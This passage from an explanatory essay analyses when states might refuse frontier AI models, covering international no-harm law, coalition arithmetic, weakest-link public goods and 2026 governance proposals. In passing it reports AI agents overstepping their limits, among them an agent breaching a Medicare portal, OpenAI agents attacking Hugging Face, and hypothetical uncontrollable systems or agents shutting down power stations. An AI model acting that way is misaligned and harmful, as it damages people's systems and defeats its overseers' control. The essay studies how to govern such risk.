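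The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body that drafts rules of international law, developed this no-harm rule into a set of articles on hazardous activities. They apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another state, including a low probability of disaster. The state where the activity takes place must:

- authorise it in advance, based on an assessment of the harm it could do abroad;
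- notify the states likely to be affected, send them the assessment, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding;
- consult them on preventive measures if they ask.

The duty is one of due diligence, which means a state must take care in proportion to the danger but need not guarantee that nothing goes wrong. After a chemical accident at the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, for example, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry properly. States likely to be affected have a right to be heard but no veto.

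If these articles applied to AI training, most of the duties would fall on the host state. A country without a frontier developer would have a right to warnings and consultation whether or not it had refused the model.

A refusal might strengthen such a country's complaint, though. The Trail tribunal drew on American court cases, including one in which Missouri failed to stop Illinois from polluting the Mississippi. Missouri's case suffered because Missouri was doing the same. A government that lets its own residents use a model freely might likewise find it harder to argue that another state was careless to allow it. The advantage of refusing would be modest, since using a finished model is different from training one.

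The refusing state also has its own duties. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* explains that a private person's acts count as the state's only if they meet a demanding test of "effective control".

As this 2026 paper notes, even financing and equipping an armed group was not enough to make a state responsible for the group's acts. So if a hacker in Lisbon attacks a Danish bank, Portugal is not the attacker. But the International Law Commission cites a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice, under which a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. Portugal could breach that duty if it knew about the hacker and did nothing.

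It is less clear how far a state must answer for risks that a foreign company controls. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls how this question divided the articles' drafters, who had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal, an Indian plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Developing countries did not want responsibility for dangers they had no means of assessing. A country that can't test or supervise a frontier model is in a similar position, and refusing the model may be the simplest way for it to take care.

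### How far the rule extends to AI

The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju writes that the UN General Assembly only took note of them, and the UN web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The general duty to prevent environmental harm abroad has a firmer basis because the International Court of Justice confirmed it in 1996.

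The articles also cover only harm that results from an activity's physical consequences. In the International Law Commission's example, a weapons stockpile falls under the articles because it might explode by accident, not because a state might decide to use the weapons. A laboratory that might leak a virus fits this condition easily, but a model that gives an attacker advice fits it poorly, since the harm depends on what the attacker decides to do. An AI agent that shut down a foreign power station on its own would be closer to the accidental explosion, although lawyers could dispute whether sending data counts as a physical consequence.

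Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. In their view, this principle and the human right to life would together oblige states to regulate the risk that AI causes human extinction.

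This is a reasonable argument about where the law could go, but it is not settled law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the principle requires, and whether it obliges a government to act or only justifies action. They also cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general law. Their argument is about extinction, so it would not cover an ordinary cyberattack. Even if states must regulate AI, they could do so by testing and licensing models instead of refusing them.

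### The danger of false security

After a refusal, ministers and the public may think they are much safer than they are. In the pandemic example, the refusal reduced expected deaths by 0.1%, while a biosecurity programme reduced them by 1%. If the government thinks the refusal has dealt with the problem, it may neglect the programme. Losing a tenth of the programme's effect would cancel the refusal's benefit, and a larger loss would leave the country in more danger than before the refusal.

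Politicians have some reason to make this mistake. They can announce a refusal in a day, while repairing old hospital computers takes years and attracts little attention when it works. We can't judge how common the mistake is from the refusals in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia, because they were short and aimed mainly at local harms. A public argument about a dangerous model could instead increase funding for defence.

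A government can reduce the danger of false security by saying plainly which harms the refusal does not prevent, and by not cutting the defence budget to pay for enforcement. If it can't do both, false security could easily increase cross-border harm by more than the refusal reduces it.

### Is refusing alone pointless?

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a US-only ban on new data centres. They write for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI that could outdo humanity as a whole). They argue that companies could build elsewhere or make better use of existing centres, while America would lose economic and military strength to China. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

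Much of this argument does not apply to a country without a frontier developer. It has no such company to drive abroad, and by refusing a model it loses the use of that model rather than an industry. But it also has no laboratory to close, so it can achieve less. Leahy and Alfour make an exception for superintelligence. They think a country should ban it even if others do not, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the country's own government. The same reasoning supports keeping AI agents from operating a power grid's switches, since this protects the country whatever its neighbours do.

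A state that is alone in refusing a model gains almost no protection against attackers abroad. Refusing can still be worthwhile if the developer wants access to that state's market enough to change its conduct everywhere, or if the government has no quicker way to get the model out of its essential services.

### Is it a duty whatever its effect?

Someone might answer that a government should not take part in a dangerous enterprise, even if staying out changes nothing. If it allowed the model, its residents' subscriptions would help pay for the next one, and it would share the blame for what that next model does. Many people reason this way when they refuse to buy stolen goods, even if the thief can easily find another buyer.

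A government that refuses a model also decides for residents who need it, such as a doctor looking for a treatment or a technician defending a hospital's network. It needs a better reason to put them at risk than its wish to avoid complicity in harm. These residents also have the right to life on which Druzin and colleagues rely.

The no-harm rule gives this view little support either. It requires appropriate measures to prevent harm or reduce its risk, and a government can't meet that requirement with a measure it knows will do almost nothing. A government that feels a duty to people abroad should start with measures that would protect more of them, such as screening orders placed with its domestic suppliers of synthetic DNA or helping to repair software that other countries use. It could then refuse the model as well, if its residents were willing to go without it.

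## What changes when states refuse together

In the pandemic example, a country with 1% of the world's would-be attackers averted 0.1 expected deaths a year at home by refusing a model. If 60 such countries refused it, each would avert 6, because every refusal protects the residents of all 60. At €5 million per death averted, the yearly benefit to each country rises from €500,000 to €30 million, or about 38 cents per resident in a country of 80 million. In the more pessimistic example, with a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths in each country, the benefit rises to €3 billion, or about €38 per resident. Each country still gives up the same model, so a refusal that is not worthwhile alone may become worthwhile if others join.

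Each member also has a reason to leave. A country that drops out gets the model back and suffers only 0.1 more deaths, because the other 59 countries' refusals still avert 5.9 deaths there. If enough members reason this way, the coalition collapses.

### Sums and weakest links

In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. With some public goods, everyone's efforts add up. A one-tonne cut in Peru's carbon dioxide emissions helps the climate as much as a one-tonne cut in Japan's.

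With other public goods, the smallest effort decides the result. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* cites the classic example of islanders building dykes against flooding, from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 paper. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so nobody gains by making the others higher. The article also counts smallpox eradication as a weakest-link good, because leaving some countries out of the vaccination programme would have put its success at risk.

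*Why cooperate?*, by the economist Scott Barrett, gives each of these two kinds its own chapter. It adds "single best efforts", which one state or a small group can supply for everyone, as when one laboratory develops a vaccine. Refusing a model belongs in the chapter on "mutual restraint", which covers agreements on what states ought not to do.

Dropping out is less tempting when the weakest effort determines how well everyone is protected. An islander who neglects his dyke floods his own house along with his neighbours', so he has good reason to maintain it if they all maintain theirs. But if one of them can't or won't maintain his, the others are wasting their money.

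| Cross-border harm | How countries' efforts to prevent it combine |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cyberattacks | They add up, since every attacker a country stops means fewer break-ins |
| Attacks through flaws in shared software | A single best effort by the software's maker protects every customer who installs the patch |
| An engineered pandemic | Close to a weakest link, since one release could reach every country |
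| Minor losses of control, such as the Medicare breach | They add up, since every well-run test means fewer incidents |
| An AI system that nobody can stop | A weakest link among the countries where developers could build one |

Pandemic risk is close to a weakest-link problem, but not exactly one, because most attackers would fail. A country that lets its residents use a dangerous model causes no pandemic in a year when none of them succeeds in starting one. How much a coalition achieves therefore depends on each attacker's chance of success.

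### A disaster that any one of 100 people could cause

Suppose 100 people, each in a different country, are trying to cause the same disaster with a model's help. Each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of disaster. The table also shows the result if each person's chance is 5%.

| Attackers left | Total risk if each has a 0.1% chance | Total risk if each has a 5% chance |
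|---|---|---|
| 100 (nobody refuses the model) | 9.5% | 99.4% |
| 99 (one country refuses it) | 9.4% | 99.4% |
| 40 (60 countries refuse it) | 3.9% | 87.1% |

If each attacker is very unlikely to succeed, each country that joins reduces the risk by about the same amount, and stopping 60% of the attackers removes 59% of the risk. If each attacker has a 5% chance of success, the same coalition removes only 12% of the risk, because at least one of the remaining 40 attackers will probably succeed. To bring the risk below 50% in that case, 87 of the 100 countries would have to join.

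The coalition also delays the disaster. If the attackers' chances stay constant, the average wait grows from about 10 years to 25 in the first case, but only from about 10 weeks to 25 in the second. An extra 15 years is long enough to develop vaccines and replace old computer systems, but an extra 15 weeks is too short for either.

The 5% case looks better for harms that can happen repeatedly. If the 100 people run criminal gangs that attack hospitals, the coalition cuts the expected number of successful attacks from five a year to two, a 60% drop, though at least one remains likely. But for a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can stop, the first disaster may matter far more than how many follow.

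These figures assume that the attackers are equally dangerous, that a refusal always stops the attacker it applies to, and that nobody moves abroad. Changing these assumptions weakens the coalition, even at a 0.1% chance each:

| Change to the example | Total risk after 60 countries refuse |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9% |
| 20 of the 60 attackers move to countries outside the coalition | 5.8% |
| Ten attackers outside the coalition pose half of the total danger | 6.5% |
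| Evasion is 0.8 and substitution 0.5, as in the pandemic example | 9.0% |

In the last row, 60 countries together stop only six attackers. Adding members does little by itself to reduce evasion, because a VPN user needs only one country where the model is still on sale. The coalition could reduce substitution by refusing every model above an agreed level of ability.

The calculation also assumes that the attackers' chances are independent, which is doubtful if they all use the same model. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is good enough to give each attacker a 5% chance of success, and that otherwise they all fail. Each attacker's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the coalition lowers the total risk only from 2.0% to 1.7%, because if the model is good enough, the 40 remaining attackers will probably cause the disaster anyway. A coalition therefore gives much less protection against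 a model that might make an attack easy for everyone than against many attackers with small, independent chances.

### Why membership matters more than numbers

An AI system that nobody can stop would probably come from one of the few laboratories that train frontier models. Suppose there are ten laboratories, with seven in one state, two in another and one in a third, and each has a 1% chance a year of producing such a system.

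| Who stops training | Laboratories still training | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 9.6% |
| Every country except the two main host states | 9 | 8.6% |
| The larger host state alone | 3 | 3.0% |
| The two main host states | 1 | 1.0% |

An agreement between two governments achieves far more than an agreement among all the others, because the others can stop training at only one of the ten laboratories. They can refuse to buy from the other nine, but that would not have stopped the agent in the Medicare portal, which ran on a model that OpenAI was not selling to anyone. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a similar problem when it came into force in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter.

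A laboratory might move to a country outside the agreement. *AI regulation*, an article on how governments compete in this area, expects governments to have to weigh two risks when their rules differ. Companies can exploit the laxest rules (regulatory arbitrage), and the rules may become a patchwork that is hard to follow. These risks may lead groups of countries to form clubs with common rules, according to the article. A club that included the main host states and the makers of advanced chips would leave a laboratory few countries to move to.

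A coalition of countries can still influence how developers train their models. Suppose better monitoring of AI agents during training would cost a developer €50 million a year, and the developer earns €5 million a year in each of 20 small countries. No single country could persuade the developer to add the monitoring, but any 11 could together, because the developer would lose €55 million a year by leaving their markets. The threat to refuse its models works only if the developer believes the members will stick together, and it might try to divide them by offering some early access to its next model.

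### Which decisions to share

Governments do not need to agree on everything about AI. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, use four factors to find the policies for which states have most reason to cooperate:

- cross-border harms, which they call externalities;
- regulatory arbitrage;
- uneven capacity, when some governments lack the means to oversee AI;
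- interoperability, when incompatible national rules divide markets or weaken safety measures.

The paper applies these factors to nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from cooperation in five: overseeing companies that provide computing power, tracing where content came from, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and setting risk management procedures. It finds lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, tracing the origin of training data, chip distribution, and reducing bias.

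This largely fits the division between local and cross-border harms. Italy could protect its residents' new chats without help from France. Australia, however, needed information from a company in California to learn about the breach of its own portal. The result for chips is more surprising, because controlling chips is one way to limit training. This may be because the few countries that produce the most advanced chips can restrict them without a worldwide agreement.

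None of the nine areas is joint refusal of a model. Governments can share test results and incident reports even if they disagree about which models to allow, and this would help countries that can't test models themselves. But the information prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. In the case of training, the developer or its host state would have to act.

### Proposals and talks in late 2026

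By early December 2026, governments had several plans for joint action on AI, but none, as described in public, would require a state to refuse a model.

Canada's plan is the most specific. In September, its prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the body would evaluate models before their release. Carney would base it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. If the AI body worked the same way, it could warn that a model was dangerous, but each government would still decide whether to refuse the model.

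The global safety board does not exist yet. On 3 December, days after an apparent cyberattack on Canadian government systems, the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the need for it had become more urgent. He did not answer directly when asked whether its creation was confirmed, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

Canada was also among 20 countries that issued a joint statement at the United Nations on 22 September. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey among the others. The 20 countries want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but the statement gives it no power to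 ban one. The United States, the most important host state, opposed even this. President Trump told the General Assembly on the same day that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The EU hopes that Mr Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a global pact easier to reach. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, writes that Brussels had failed to win him over before the vote, and that surveys linked the Democrats' victory partly to worries about AI and data centres. A pact could require its members to refuse certain models, but Uuk's summary mentions no such duty. The open letter to EU leaders called for them to back Canada's board and for the EU to be able to check what developers report about their computing power and test results. Any agreement to limit training would need such checks.

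An agreement between the United States and China would matter most. On 25 September, after a summit between their presidents, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported. These could help the two governments warn each other about a runaway agent, but neither measure commits either government to withholding a model.

An earlier American announcement came closer to a joint refusal. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of a Geneva security institute, reports that in May the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Even if both governments kept to it, each could still train and sell such models. The protocol also seems unlikely to cover state-backed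 hackers such as the GTG-1002 group.

The piece argues that governments are converging on four extreme risks: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that their operators can't control. It says nobody disputes these four but calls the last the most debated, so the agreement is weaker than it suggests. Governments can also agree on a danger without agreeing to refuse models. For example, an American order of June 2026 sets up voluntary testing, with up to 30 days of government access before release, and rejects mandatory licences.

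Its proposed threshold would be more useful to a coalition. The threshold would bring extra scrutiny to models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and are also well ahead of earlier models in ability. A coalition could refuse every model above such a threshold, but it would have to lower the threshold as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power.

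### Why a binding agreement is difficult

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe four groups of obstacles, including the rivalry between the United States and China. They argue that the American government has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

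They also consider international institutions too weak. The UN has little power to enforce rules on technology, and because it seeks consensus, it tends to adopt wording that nobody objects to. Governments have far less money and expertise than the companies they would regulate. By their account, Britain's initial £100 million for its AI institute, over two years, was less than major laboratories spend in a week. Governments also disagree about what AI systems can do and whose evidence to trust.

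An agreement to stop training would protect people most from a loss of control, but these obstacles make it harder to reach than an agreement to stop sales. Anyone can check whether a model is on sale in Brazil, but checking what a laboratory is training may require giving inspectors the access that China rejects.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board, which Canada used as the model for its own proposal. Their paper came out in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By the end of September, Canada had proposed its board, 20 countries had issued their statement and the two rivals had announced a dialogue. This partly fits their argument, but by December none of these steps had created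 a binding duty. The incidents may have done too little damage to overcome the obstacles.

The paper says the American government prefers to shield AI companies from any regulation. This is less convincing now, because three months later the government forced one of them to withdraw its best model, Fable 5. The United States will sometimes restrict a model it considers dangerous, but it has not agreed to let other countries share in the decision.

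Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare in advance by drafting treaty texts, agreeing which AI risks are unacceptable and working out how to shut a model down. A draft treaty could name the conditions under which all members would refuse a model, so that they would not have to start negotiating during an emergency.

### What joint control costs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can take a long time to negotiate. Italy ordered its block of ChatGPT ten days after the data breach. If it had first needed the consent of 59 other governments, OpenAI might have kept collecting Italians' chats for many more months. A treaty can avoid this delay by setting a minimum, leaving each member free to refuse additional models. But when the coalition refused a model,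 a member that considered it safe would still have to withhold it from its doctors and engineers.

Governments would also learn less from one another. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated the effect of Italy's ChatGPT block by comparing Italian programmers with those in Austria, France and Spain, who still had access. If all of Europe had blocked it on the same day, they would have had no similar group nearby for comparison. Different national rules help researchers find out which ones work, and this is most useful for local harms, where one country's mistake does less damage to its neighbours.

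As more countries refuse a model, the loss to cyber defense can also grow faster than the coalition. When one country refuses a model, its banks still receive patches from foreign software makers that use it. If those makers' countries join the refusal, the makers can no longer use the model to find flaws, and their customers everywhere are more exposed. A joint refusal therefore needs a joint exemption for defenders that gives makers of shared software access first.

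*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to weigh the case for a single AI organisation. One risk is that a single body's errors spread to every member. If a body with 60 member countries wrongly clears a model, all 60 admit it, whereas 60 separate regulators would have had more chances to notice the danger.

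The companies that a joint body oversees may also gain too much influence over it. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few Silicon Valley firms setting the standard and then trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". He was criticising a request from Anthropic's chief executive for looser competition rules, so that American companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez has his own interest here, since strict rules could be harder for a smaller competitor to meet. But the largest developers could gain this kind of influence over a technology stability board if it relied on them for its tests and experts. Its members would have to pay for their own testers to prevent that.
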